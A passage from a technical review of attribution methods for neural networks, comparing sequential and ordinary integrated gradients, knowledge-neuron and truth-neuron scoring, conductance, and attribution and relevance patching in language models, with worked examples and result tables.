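A log-odds result of −1.19 means that masking the sequential method's top words typically cut the predicted class's probability to about 30% of its original value. Masking IG's top words cut it to about 37%. The sequential method did better even when both methods used 250 gradients.

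Increasing the steps from 50 to 250 cut IG's completeness gap by four fifths, but the sequential method's gap stayed close to 5 with either 10 or 50 steps. That gap comes from interactions between words. The sequential method's other measures improved slightly with more steps. Since both of its runs estimate the same leave-one-out scores, the improvement must come from smaller integration errors, which plain masking avoids.

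Across all models and datasets, the sequential method beat IG in 23 of 27 comparisons. IG did better on log-odds and comprehensiveness for DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes, on sufficiency for RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, and on comprehensiveness for RoBERTa on IMDB (0.441 against 0.404).

Enguehard also tried the padding token, a filler that brings texts to equal length, as the baseline. With this baseline the sequential method won all 27 comparisons, mainly because IG did much worse. For DistilBERT on SST2, IG's log-odds result was −1.96 with the mask token but only −0.95 with padding. The sequential method's result was −2.02 with the mask token and −1.99 with padding.

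Sanyal and Ren had tried a different fix for IG, Discretized Integrated Gradients, which still moves all the words together but bends each word's path to pass close to the vectors of real words. They reported that, with the padding baseline, it outperformed IG and other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. When Enguehard used the mask token as the baseline instead, ordinary IG beat Discretized Integrated Gradients in 26 of 27 comparisons. For these models, choosing a better baseline helped IG more than bending the paths toward real words did.

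Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, changed both the path and the baseline. Their method uses the mask token as its baseline, but their SST2 results for ordinary IG are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the new path. For DistilBERT on SST2, their method had a log-odds score of −1.65, worse than the −1.96 Enguehard measured for ordinary IG with the mask token. Their path is complete in theory, but the median completeness gap in their experiments was between 15% and 31%.

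### Whether deletion tests favour deletion scores

Enguehard concluded that good explanations depend on keeping the interpolated sentences close in meaning to the original. But the sequential method may do well on the tests simply because it scores each word by the effect of masking it, and the tests measure the effect of masking or removing the highest-scoring words.

The log-odds test probably replaced words with whichever token was serving as the baseline, since its results changed with that token even for gradient times input, which has no baseline. For BERT on SST2, that method's log-odds result was −0.454 in the padding experiments and −0.263 in the mask experiments, while its comprehensiveness and sufficiency stayed the same.

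In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) proved that no method can beat leave-one-out on two other deletion tests. One test removes the top-ranked word and checks whether the model's decision changes. The other removes each word separately and checks whether the scores rank the words by the size of the effect. Leave-one-out scores are those effects, so they rank the words perfectly.

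That guarantee does not hold when a test removes several words together, because the words may interact. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", in which removing any one adjective may change nothing. How much advantage leave-one-out keeps at 20% of the words therefore has to be measured. Enguehard did not include plain masking, which would have been a useful comparison.

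Zhou and Shah did compare plain leave-one-out with IG, using a RoBERTa model and sentences averaging 19 words. They removed words one after another in order of importance, and averaged the results over every number of words removed:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Search for the best order | 0.740 | 0.020 |
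| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Leave-one-out and IG were almost tied. LIME did better than both. It fits a linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the sentence. Those copies usually lack several words at once, as the test inputs do. The search did best because it looked directly for the order that would score highest on the test.

IG's baseline here was a vector of zeros. Enguehard describes the padding token's vector as zeros too, and with that baseline, IG scored well below the sequential method on comprehensiveness for RoBERTa on SST2 (0.227 against 0.398). The two studies differ in several ways that might explain this. Zhou and Shah deleted words instead of masking them, and their averages include far larger deletions than 20%. For sufficiency, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) falls between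 these approaches, averaging over four cuts that keep between 5% and 50% of the words. Testing only a 20% cut can miss that a method does better than another there but worse at other cuts.

Zhou and Shah also proved that comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the order of the scores. The log-odds test does too, because it uses the scores only to choose which words to mask. The sequential method's large completeness gap and the final division by the norm therefore don't affect its results on these tests.

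### What normalisation removes

Suppose masking each word in turn lowers the model's output by 0.40 and 0.30 in one two-word review, and by 0.004 and 0.003 in another. The norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares, is 0.5 for the first review and 0.005 for the second. Dividing by the norm gives scores of 0.8 and 0.6 in both reviews. This keeps the order, signs and ratios within each review but removes the hundredfold difference between them.

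Normalised scores also depend on the length of the text. Four words with equal effects score 0.5 each, while 25 words with equal effects score 0.2 each. The scores sum to 2 in the first case and 5 in the second, whatever the model's output, so normalisation doesn't restore completeness either.

The loss matters most when words are redundant. In the sentence with three adjectives, each one-word effect might be close to zero, and the unnormalised scores would show this. Normalisation would enlarge these effects, and any integration error in them, until they looked as large as those in a sentence where one word decides the outcome.

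### Removing one input or many

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, had already written occlusion as an integral of the gradient with one input moving. They also devised a test that covers deletions of different sizes. A method satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n inputs, its scores φ add up to the effect of removing the whole set:

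$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i=f(x)-f(b_S,x_{-S}).$$

Leave-one-out satisfies sensitivity-1 by definition. IG satisfies sensitivity-n when n is the total number of inputs, because sensitivity-n is then the same as completeness. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they studied satisfies sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly.

They then tested each method by removing 100 random sets of n inputs and calculating the correlation between the summed scores and the actual changes in output. They repeated this for values of n up to about 80% of the inputs and averaged the results over 1,000 examples from each dataset. The models included several small networks for handwritten digits, two image classifiers, and two networks that classified film reviews by sentiment.

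Occlusion was best at identifying the few most important inputs, but its correlation fell steadily as n increased. Ancona and colleagues recommended IG and similar methods for capturing the combined effect of many inputs. On a very simple sentiment network, all the methods gave the same results, with nearly perfect correlation for almost every n, because the network was close to linear.

On an image of a handwritten zero, IG gave high scores to the empty space inside the digit, while occlusion did not. Background pixels could receive nonzero scores only because their stored value differed from the zero baseline. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels in order of their scores, occlusion's ranking lowered the output faster at first, but IG's ranking had the larger effect after about 20 pixels. They suggest that no single pixel in the middle matters much, but that removing several together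 makes the image look less like a zero.

Sensitivity-n is defined by whether sums of scores equal changes in the output, but the correlation doesn't measure whether they are equal. Multiplying every score by the same positive factor leaves the correlation unchanged. Adding the same constant to every score also leaves it unchanged, because all the sums for a given n shift by the same amount. Leave-one-out scores can therefore have a large completeness gap and still do well on this test. A high correlation supports relative comparisons between sets of the same size, but it isn't evidence that the scores are accurate shares of the output.

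The choice of coordinates also matters on real images. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the attribution map was concentrated on the main subject only with the larger squares.

### How far rankings disagree

Sarpong and Commey take their figure for the disagreement between methods, a median rank correlation below 0.5, from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). Its results vary too much for a single median to summarize well. Krishna and colleagues compared IG, gradient times input, LIME, KernelSHAP (an estimate of the Shapley value), the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

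For a network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several examples. On news articles, the comparison covered the top 11 words under each method, about a quarter of a typical text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of those words had the same position in both rankings. This measure is very strict. If two rankings are identical except that one moves the twelfth word to first place, the other words in its top 11 each shift down one place, so no positions match even though the two lists share 10 words.

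On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, but 0.001 between IG and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels. Some of this disagreement would occur even without interactions. Ancona and colleagues describe a linear model of two investments, in which $100,000 grows by a factor of 1.05 and $1,000 grows by a factor of 10. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks first. IG, gradient times input and leave-one-out all rank the first investment higher, because it contributes $105,000 to the final amount and the second contributes $10,000. Krishna and colleagues found a similar division on the defendant data. IG agreed strongly with gradient times input, and SmoothGrad with the plain gradient, but the plain gradient disagreed with both IG and gradient times input.

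They did not test leave-one-out, so these figures don't measure how often its order differs from IG's on trained models. They also interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 24 said that values from different methods were not directly comparable. Most cared about which features ranked highest (21 of 25) and in what order (18 of 25), and 21 had seen methods disagree in practice.

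### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The early tests of the sequential method used small classifiers. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that IG with a baseline of zeros performs poorly on large language models. Near the start of the path, the input is unlike anything in the training data, and the model concentrates its attention on a few positions almost regardless of content. These "attention sinks" then dominate the scores. This result supports Enguehard's concern about moving all the words together and suggests that the sequential method should do better on such models.

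Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, tested both on six language models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. The models completed factual statements, predicted a word related to one much earlier in the text, or continued a biography. The tests randomly hid part of each word's vector, in proportion to the word's score, so the relative sizes of the scores mattered as well as their order. The results below are averages over the six models, on a logarithmic scale where zero means no better than random scores:

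| Method | Facts | Related words | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Sequential IG | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.55 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |

The sequential method beat IG only on biographies. The related-word results may be unreliable, because the published figures for two different models are identical to four decimal places for eight of the ten methods tested. This is probably a copying error.

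Occlusion beat the sequential method on all three tasks, although the two should rank words the same way if they use the same baseline and the sequential method sums each word's components. The implementations must therefore have differed in the baseline, in how they combined the components, or in the accuracy of the integration. How the components are combined can make a large difference. *Jacobian Scopes*, for example, scores a word by the length of its vector of IG components, which discards the signs and so loses completeness.

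Noiser, the new method, did best on every task. It also changes one word at a time, but it adds a limited amount of random noise to the word's vector instead of replacing it. The test, too, damages word vectors only partly, so Noiser may have an advantage similar to the one leave-one-out has when a test deletes single words.

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared the sequential method with IG on a RoBERTa-based model that measures how strongly a text expresses agency, the pursuit of goals. The texts were tweets, film reviews and stories about verbal aggression, and both methods used a baseline of zeros. The sequential method did better only on comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about 10 tokens (words or pieces of words). Removing 20% of such a text means removing one or two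 tokens, which is close to what a leave-one-out score measures. This similarity can't explain the sequential method's good results on IMDB in Enguehard's tests, however, because those reviews were much longer.

Aghababaei and colleagues also found that the mask token was the worst of four baselines for IG on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, though the differences were small. Enguehard had found that using the mask token instead of padding greatly improved IG. On Aghababaei and colleagues' shortest texts, the sequential method took 4.7 seconds per text and IG took 0.45 seconds. They chose IG for the rest of their work.

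## Scoring neurons one at a time inside language models

A coordinate can also be a number that the model computes internally. In BERT and other language models, each layer contains a feed-forward block that expands a word's vector into a longer list of numbers and then compresses it again. Each number in the longer list is the activation of a neuron. In one common view, the block is a memory in which a neuron responds to a pattern in the text and adds its own stored vector to the result. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used attribution scores to look for the neurons that express particular facts.

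### The knowledge-neuron score

Dai and colleagues gave BERT-base sentences with the answer masked, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and took the probability P of the correct answer as the output. If a neuron has activation w̄ at the masked position, its score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}=\bar w\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha .$$

The neuron's activation moves from 0 to its actual value, and a 20-step Riemann sum approximates the integral. Because only this neuron's activation changes, the integral equals its leave-one-out score, P(w̄) − P(0), the probability lost when that neuron alone is set to zero.

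Inside a network, holding the other coordinates fixed means keeping the values of neurons in the same and earlier layers while later layers recompute theirs. The score of a neuron in the fifth layer therefore includes its indirect effects through neurons in later layers.

### Thresholds relative to the largest score

Dai and colleagues first kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score for the prompt. They repeated this with an average of about nine wordings of each fact and kept only the neurons that passed for most of the wordings. This second filter should remove neurons that respond to grammar or to a particular phrase.

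The required share of wordings started at 70%. For each relation, such as "capital of", the researchers moved it up or down in steps of 5 percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The final average was 4.13. It is small partly because the procedure kept it in that range, so it isn't enough on its own to show that a model stores a fact in only a few neurons.

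The first filter uses only ratios between scores, so a completeness gap doesn't change which neurons pass as long as it inflates all the scores by the same factor. But the filter also does not account for the absolute size of the effects, so the most important neuron passes even if it changes the probability by only 0.0001.

A threshold of this kind also depends on the output scale, even though the order of positive leave-one-out scores does not. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.50 without neuron A and to 0.85 without neuron B. The scores are 0.40 and 0.05, so B is below the threshold of 0.08. On the log-odds scale, the scores are 2.20 and 0.46, so B passes the threshold of 0.44.

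### What happened when the neurons were suppressed

Dai and colleagues tested the selected neurons by changing all of a fact's neurons at once. For comparison, they ran the same selection procedure with each neuron's activation as its score:

| | Neurons chosen by attribution | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in correct probability when set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in correct probability when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
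| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

The first two rows are averages of relative changes, so a 29% fall would lower a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43. The last two rows show why activation was a weak method to compare against. It often chose the same neurons for different facts, presumably because those neurons are active in almost any sentence.

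Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the vectors that about four selected neurons add to the result. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from each and added eight times the new answer's. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended new answer in 34.4%. Editing the same number of random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one.

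These experiments are good evidence that the selected sets affect the answers, but they say much less about the individual scores. Suppose that suppressing four neurons together lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.35. At least three patterns could produce that result:

| How the four neurons work | Leave-one-out score of each | Sum of the scores | Effect of suppressing all four |
|---|---|---|---|
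| Equal, independent effects | 0.0375 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| All four needed | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Any one suffices | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

The joint effect also doesn't show whether every neuron in the set belongs there, or whether the filters left out others that matter as much. With four neurons, running the model with all 16 combinations of suppressed and active neurons would show whether each one belongs and measure every interaction within the set. Dai and colleagues listed interactions between knowledge neurons as future work.

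The doubling test goes beyond the range that the scores cover, since the integral stops at the actual activation. If the output were linear in the selected activations, doubling them would raise the probability by as much as removing them lowered it. The average changes are close, but the two changes may still differ for individual facts.

An open-source replication, *knowledge neurons*, found broadly similar effects in another version of BERT-base. Suppressing the neurons of supposedly unrelated facts had slightly more effect than in the original study, possibly because some of those facts were related.

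### The formula does not fit the run time

BERT-base has 12 layers with 3,072 of these neurons each, or 36,864 in total. With a separate 20-step path for every neuron, nine prompts would need about 6.6 million gradient computations. Dai and colleagues reported that finding the neurons for a fact with nine prompts took 13.3 seconds on average on V100 graphics processors. Computing 6.6 million gradients in that time would require about 500,000 per second. The forward passes alone, on ten-token prompts, would need several times the peak speed of a V100.

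If all 3,072 neurons in a layer moved together, each gradient computation would give the derivatives for all of them. Nine prompts would then need only 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160 gradients, or about 160 per second, which is plausible. The replication took about a day on a good graphics processor to cover the full dataset of 253,448 prompts, which also suggests that the neurons in each layer moved together. Separate paths would have required over two million gradients per second, rather than about 700.

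The run times therefore suggest that both programs moved many neurons at once, although the published formula moves only one. The run times aren't enough to determine exactly which neurons moved together. Moving all 12 layers at once would take even less time.

Moving a whole layer along a straight line gives IG scores for that layer, as in the method Apollo Research describes, instead of leave-one-out scores. The scores in each layer would then add up to the effect of setting all that layer's neurons at the masked position to zero.

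The same selection rule can then choose different neurons. Suppose the probability of the correct answer is

P = 0.1 + 0.6(a + b − ab) + 0.1c,

where a, b and c are neurons in one layer, each with an actual activation of 1. Either a or b is enough to supply most of the probability.

| | a | b | c | Neurons above 0.2 × the largest score | Probability after suppressing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
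| One neuron moves at a time | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | c | 0.7 |
| The layer moves together | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | a, b and c | 0.1 |

The probability starts at 0.8, so suppression lowers it by 12.5% in the first case and 87.5% in the second. If Dai and colleagues did move whole layers, their suppression results would be evidence for IG's selection of neurons rather than leave-one-out's.

### Moving the input and letting the neurons follow

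Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, had already proposed a method that moves neurons jointly. Their score, conductance, starts with the ordinary IG path from a baseline input to the actual input. As the input moves, the network computes the activation hⱼ(t) of each neuron j, and its conductance is

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{dt}\,dt .$$

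Lundstrom and colleagues credit Shrikumar and colleagues with recognising that conductance can be written as a path integral over the neurons. This form also suggests a method that needs less computation, which is to multiply the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron's activation since the previous step.

The neurons' path is usually curved, and an activation can rise and then fall. A neuron can therefore have nonzero conductance even if its activation is the same at the baseline and the input. For example, if its activation rises while the output is sensitive to it and falls back while the output is not, the fall does not cancel the rise's contribution to the total.

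The conductances in a layer add up to f(x) − f(b) if all the information passes through that layer. But each layer of a language model also passes its input forward unchanged, so part of the output difference bypasses the feed-forward neurons, and their conductances add up only to the rest.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier, scoring filters, which are groups of neurons that look for the same pattern in different parts of an image. For each of 100 images, they took the ten highest-scoring filters under each method, removed them one at a time and compared the scores with the effects. In a second test, they used each method to choose filters that were important for a class of images, then trained new classifiers on those filters alone:

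| Score | Correlation with effect of removing one filter | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Average gradient along the path | 0.49 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Gradient times activation best predicted the effect of removing one filter, as expected of a linear estimate of that effect. Conductance was better for choosing a group of filters that could together identify a class. The first test therefore favours a score that estimates the quantity it measures, much as deletion tests on text can favour leave-one-out.

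Dhamdhere and colleagues then removed filters cumulatively, starting with those of highest conductance. The classifier's prediction changed after an average of 3.7 removals. When they ranked filters by the average-gradient score instead, removing the top ten changed the prediction for only 5 of the 100 images. They reported no such figure for gradient times activation.

Removing high-scoring neurons doesn't always lower the output. For a picture of two traffic lights, Lundstrom and colleagues calculated how much of the IG score for the area around the right-hand light passed through each neuron in one layer. When they removed the top 1% of neurons by this measure, the classifier's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996, and the IG scores of the pixels shifted from the right-hand light to the left-hand one. This shift showed that the classifier now relied on the other light, which the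 confidence alone would not have revealed.

Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) applied the path form of conductance to a BERT-based model that judges whether a passage answers a search query. They call the method Neuron Integrated Gradients in their paper, *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*. They needed a baseline that removed the model's preference for one answer, measured as the probability of "relevant" minus the probability of "not relevant". This difference averaged 1 on the original examples, 0.67 when zero vectors replaced all the words, and 0.21 when padding tokens replaced them. It stayed at 1 when either substitute replaced only the query. They therefore used padding for both the query and the passage.

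The name can cause confusion. In *Neuron Attribution*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library Captum, "Neuron Integrated Gradients" is a method that explains one neuron's activation in terms of the model's inputs. But Vast and colleagues used a method that explains the model's output in terms of its neurons.

### The one-neuron formula in larger models

Recent work on larger models still uses the one-neuron formula. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that help a model choose true answers over false ones. They took the difference between each neuron's scores for the correct and incorrect answers. By the formula as written, this difference is the neuron's leave-one-out effect on the gap between the two answers' probabilities.

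They kept neurons that passed a threshold relative to the largest value on at least 40% of examples, then suppressed them all together. The figures below show accuracy before and after on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on MMLU, a general knowledge test:

| Model | Neurons suppressed | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7% → 58.6% | 62.1% → 62.7% |
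| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6% → 49.9% | 51.9% → 44.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8% → 49.4% | 50.8% → 28.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2% → 43.3% | 61.3% → 53.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 181 | 58.1% → 50.0% | 45.2% → 44.7% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9% → 49.4% | 58.7% → 55.7% |

Suppressing the same number of random neurons changed accuracy on TruthfulQA by less than one percentage point, so the selected neurons matter. It is less certain that they encode truthfulness. OLMo-2-7B started near the 50% expected from guessing between TruthfulQA's two options, so its accuracy there had little room to fall. But its MMLU accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which looks more like general damage than a loss of truthfulness. Li and colleagues set the threshold by hand for each model, because a low threshold selected neurons whose removal stopped the model from following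 instructions.

Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that a model would do better without. Their formula scales one neuron's incoming weights from zero to their actual values, instead of scaling its activation. In the models they tested, a neuron with zero incoming weights has zero activation, so the two paths differ only between their end points. When only one neuron changes, the exact score depends only on the end points, so it is again the effect of removing that neuron, here on the model's highest raw output score.

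Ali and colleagues averaged the scores over ten examples and then removed the top-scoring neurons of a single layer, in steps from 5% to 40%. They chose the layer and percentage that gave the best accuracy on a small set of examples. For Llama-2-7B, this raised accuracy on MMLU from 44.9% to 49.7%, while removing random neurons generally did not help. The method uses the scores only to rank candidates and measures the effect of removing them together directly. Single-neuron scores could hardly predict that joint effect when thousands of neurons are removed.

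The run-time problem gets worse as models get larger. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, so a separate 20-step path for each neuron would take over nine million gradient computations for one prompt. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) say that existing attribution methods struggle to score individual neurons because they need too much computation, and propose a method that needs less.

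### Criticism of the knowledge-neuron claim

The most direct criticism is that these neurons may not store knowledge. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same methods to grammar and found neurons that were localised in much the same way as those for facts. If the procedure finds a few neurons for almost any task, finding some for a fact is weak evidence that the model stores knowledge there. They also found that editing the neurons could change probabilities considerably without changing which answer the model preferred. Dai and colleagues' average fall of 29% is compatible with this, since an answer whose probability falls from 0.60 to 0.43 still ranks first if no other answer exceeds 0.40.

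*Knowledge Localization* (2024) challenges the assumption behind the second filter, that different wordings of a fact rely on the same neurons. It proposes that the relevant neurons depend on the query, and reports that an editing method based on this idea works better. If the neurons do depend on the query, keeping only those that most wordings share could discard neurons that matter a great deal for one wording.

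## Estimating single-component effects from one gradient

The neuron scores above used an activation of zero as the baseline. Activation patching instead uses the same component's value on a different prompt. For example, in the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A contrasting prompt might change the second "John" to "Mary", making "John" the correct continuation.

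To patch one component, a researcher runs the model on the first prompt, replaces that component's activation with its value from the contrasting prompt, lets the later layers recompute, and records the change in the output. The component is often an attention head, which moves information between words, or an MLP (feed-forward) block. The output is usually the logit difference, here the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

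If x is the activations on the first prompt and b is those on the contrasting prompt, the effect of component i is the leave-one-out score f(x) − f(bᵢ, x₋ᵢ). Some researchers instead insert one activation from the first prompt into the contrasting run, which gives the add-one score. Researchers call both methods activation patching.

In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) mention, as an argument for this kind of baseline, that each component only takes values it really has on some prompt. But one activation from one prompt may never occur together with all the others from another prompt.

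The contrasting prompt also determines what the score measures. A head that behaves identically on both prompts scores zero, even if the model depends on it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared swapping a word in the prompt with adding random noise to the word vectors. The two methods identified different attention heads on IOI. On factual recall, the peak effect of the MLP blocks was two to five times as large with noise as with swapping.

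### Attribution patching

Exact patching takes one forward pass per component. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects at once with a first-order Taylor expansion. Writing uᵢ for xᵢ − bᵢ, we have

$$f(x)-f(b_i,x_{-i})\;\approx\;u_i\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

This is the one-gradient score at x, with a dot product because each component's activation is a vector. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give every uᵢ, and one backward pass gives every gradient. These scores would be proportional to the IG scores if the output were homogeneous around the contrasting prompt's activations, but language models don't generally satisfy that condition.

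The same idea works for the connections between components, called edges. In a language model, each component adds its output to a running total that later components read. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of changing only what component v reads from component u. It multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient at v's input. Under one common way of counting, GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, so exact patching would take 32,491 forward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang scored all of them with EAP on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds (*When Attribution Patching Lies*, 2026).

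The estimate can be badly wrong if the output is flat at the clean activation. Suppose the probability of the right answer depends on one activation a through

$$f(a)=\sigma(10a-5),$$

where σ again turns log-odds into a probability. The activation is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrasting one, so patching lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.007, a fall of 0.987. The slope at a = 1 is only 0.066, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.066, about 15 times too small. On a steep part of the curve, the estimate is too large instead. If the clean activation were 0.6, it would predict a fall of 1.18, which is impossible for a probability. The true fall would be 0.72.

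Zhang and Wang compared the rankings of attention heads under attribution patching and exact patching using Kendall's τ, the share of head pairs that the two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. τ ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on IOI to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts. If there are no ties, these values mean that the two methods agreed on the order of about 68% to 86% of pairs.

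### Two different errors

Even exact single effects may fail to predict what happens when many components change together. Expanding the joint change to second order separates this problem from the error in attribution patching:

$$f(x)-f(b)\;\approx\;\sum_i u_i\cdot g_i\;-\;\tfrac12\sum_i u_i^{\top}H_{ii}u_i\;-\;\sum_{i<j}u_i^{\top}H_{ij}u_j .$$

Here gᵢ is the gradient for component i, and the H terms are second derivatives, all evaluated at x. Attribution patching uses only the first sum. The second sum is the curvature it misses in each single-component effect. The third sum contains interactions between components, which even exact measurements of single-component effects leave out.

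For the earlier function x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, attribution patching correctly estimates that removing either input alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Adding the single effects therefore fails to predict the joint effect, even when each single effect is estimated exactly.

### Integrating along a path

One remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In the one-variable example, averaging over the five points 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 gives an estimated fall of 0.980, close to the true 0.987. With many components, the result depends on which activations move together:

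| Method | What moves | Gradient computations per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single-head IG | one head's activation | steps × heads |
| EAP-IG-activations | the activations of one layer | steps × layers |
| EAP-IG-inputs | the word vectors, and every later activation follows | steps |

Single-head IG takes more computation than direct patching and only approximates the exact patching effect. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, ten-step IG would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, while direct patching would take 1,024 forward passes. Zhang and Wang estimate that the ten-step version would take about 25 days on one GPU for one task.

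The two EAP-IG variants save computation by moving many activations together, so their scores include parts of the interactions. For x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, moving both inputs together gives each a score of ½ instead of zero, the effect of removing it alone. This is an error when predicting the effect of removing one component, but it helps when looking for a set of components that matters.

EAP-IG-inputs also differs from conductance because it multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, instead of multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step. The two agree if the activation changes at a constant rate, but it usually doesn't inside a network.

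### Relevance patching

Relevance patching keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a fixed total of credit backwards from layer to layer. It still takes a single backward pass. For a nonlinear function h, the usual relevance rule uses the ratio h(z)/z instead of the slope. At z = 3, tanh(z) is 0.995, its slope is 0.01, and the ratio is 0.33. If z falls to 0, the ratio predicts the change in tanh exactly.

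The rule offers no such guarantee for other baselines. For example, if z falls from 3 to 2, the output falls by 0.03. The slope gives an estimate of 0.01, while the ratio, which the relevance estimate uses, gives a less accurate 0.33. Tests on real models therefore matter more than the rule's behaviour in simple cases.

*RelP* (2025) measured the correlation between estimated and exact effects on 100 IOI prompts. In nine comparisons across three sizes of GPT-2, the correlations ranged from 0.006 to 0.979 for attribution patching and from 0.853 to 0.993 for relevance patching. Relevance patching's estimates correlated more strongly with the exact effects in eight of the nine, most clearly for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Like the correlations that Ancona and colleagues measured, these are better evidence of the relative sizes of effects than of their absolute sizes.

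### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang instead estimate the missing curvature term. They compute the gradient, then differentiate its product with the activation change. This second backward pass gives the curvature in the direction of the change without computing the whole matrix of second derivatives. In the one-variable example, the correction adds 0.328 to the estimate of 0.066, for a total of 0.394, which is closer to the true effect but still less than half of it.

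For large changes, the method divides the path into K steps and applies the correction at each one. The bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². Five steps give 0.994 in the example.

They tested the method on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Besides IOI, the tasks included completing facts and Greater-Than, where a model must finish a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" with a later year. Their main measure was the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

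| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Single-head IG, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

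On Pythia-410M, the activation changes were so large that a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

Curvature can't explain all of the remaining error. Single-head IG should approach the exact effect as the number of steps increases, but on Pythia-410M its error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. The estimates must differ from the reference measurements in some other way, which may also explain why the errors on factual prompts stay so high.

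The correction saves time only if one calculation can serve many heads, because the one-step version takes two backward passes per head and the five-step version takes ten, while measuring a head exactly takes one forward pass. Zhang and Wang describe computing the curvature term for all heads together and reading off each head's part. By the expansion above, that part also contains half of the head's interaction with each of the other heads. To second order, the result is therefore the IG score for moving all the heads together, not the effect of moving that head alone.

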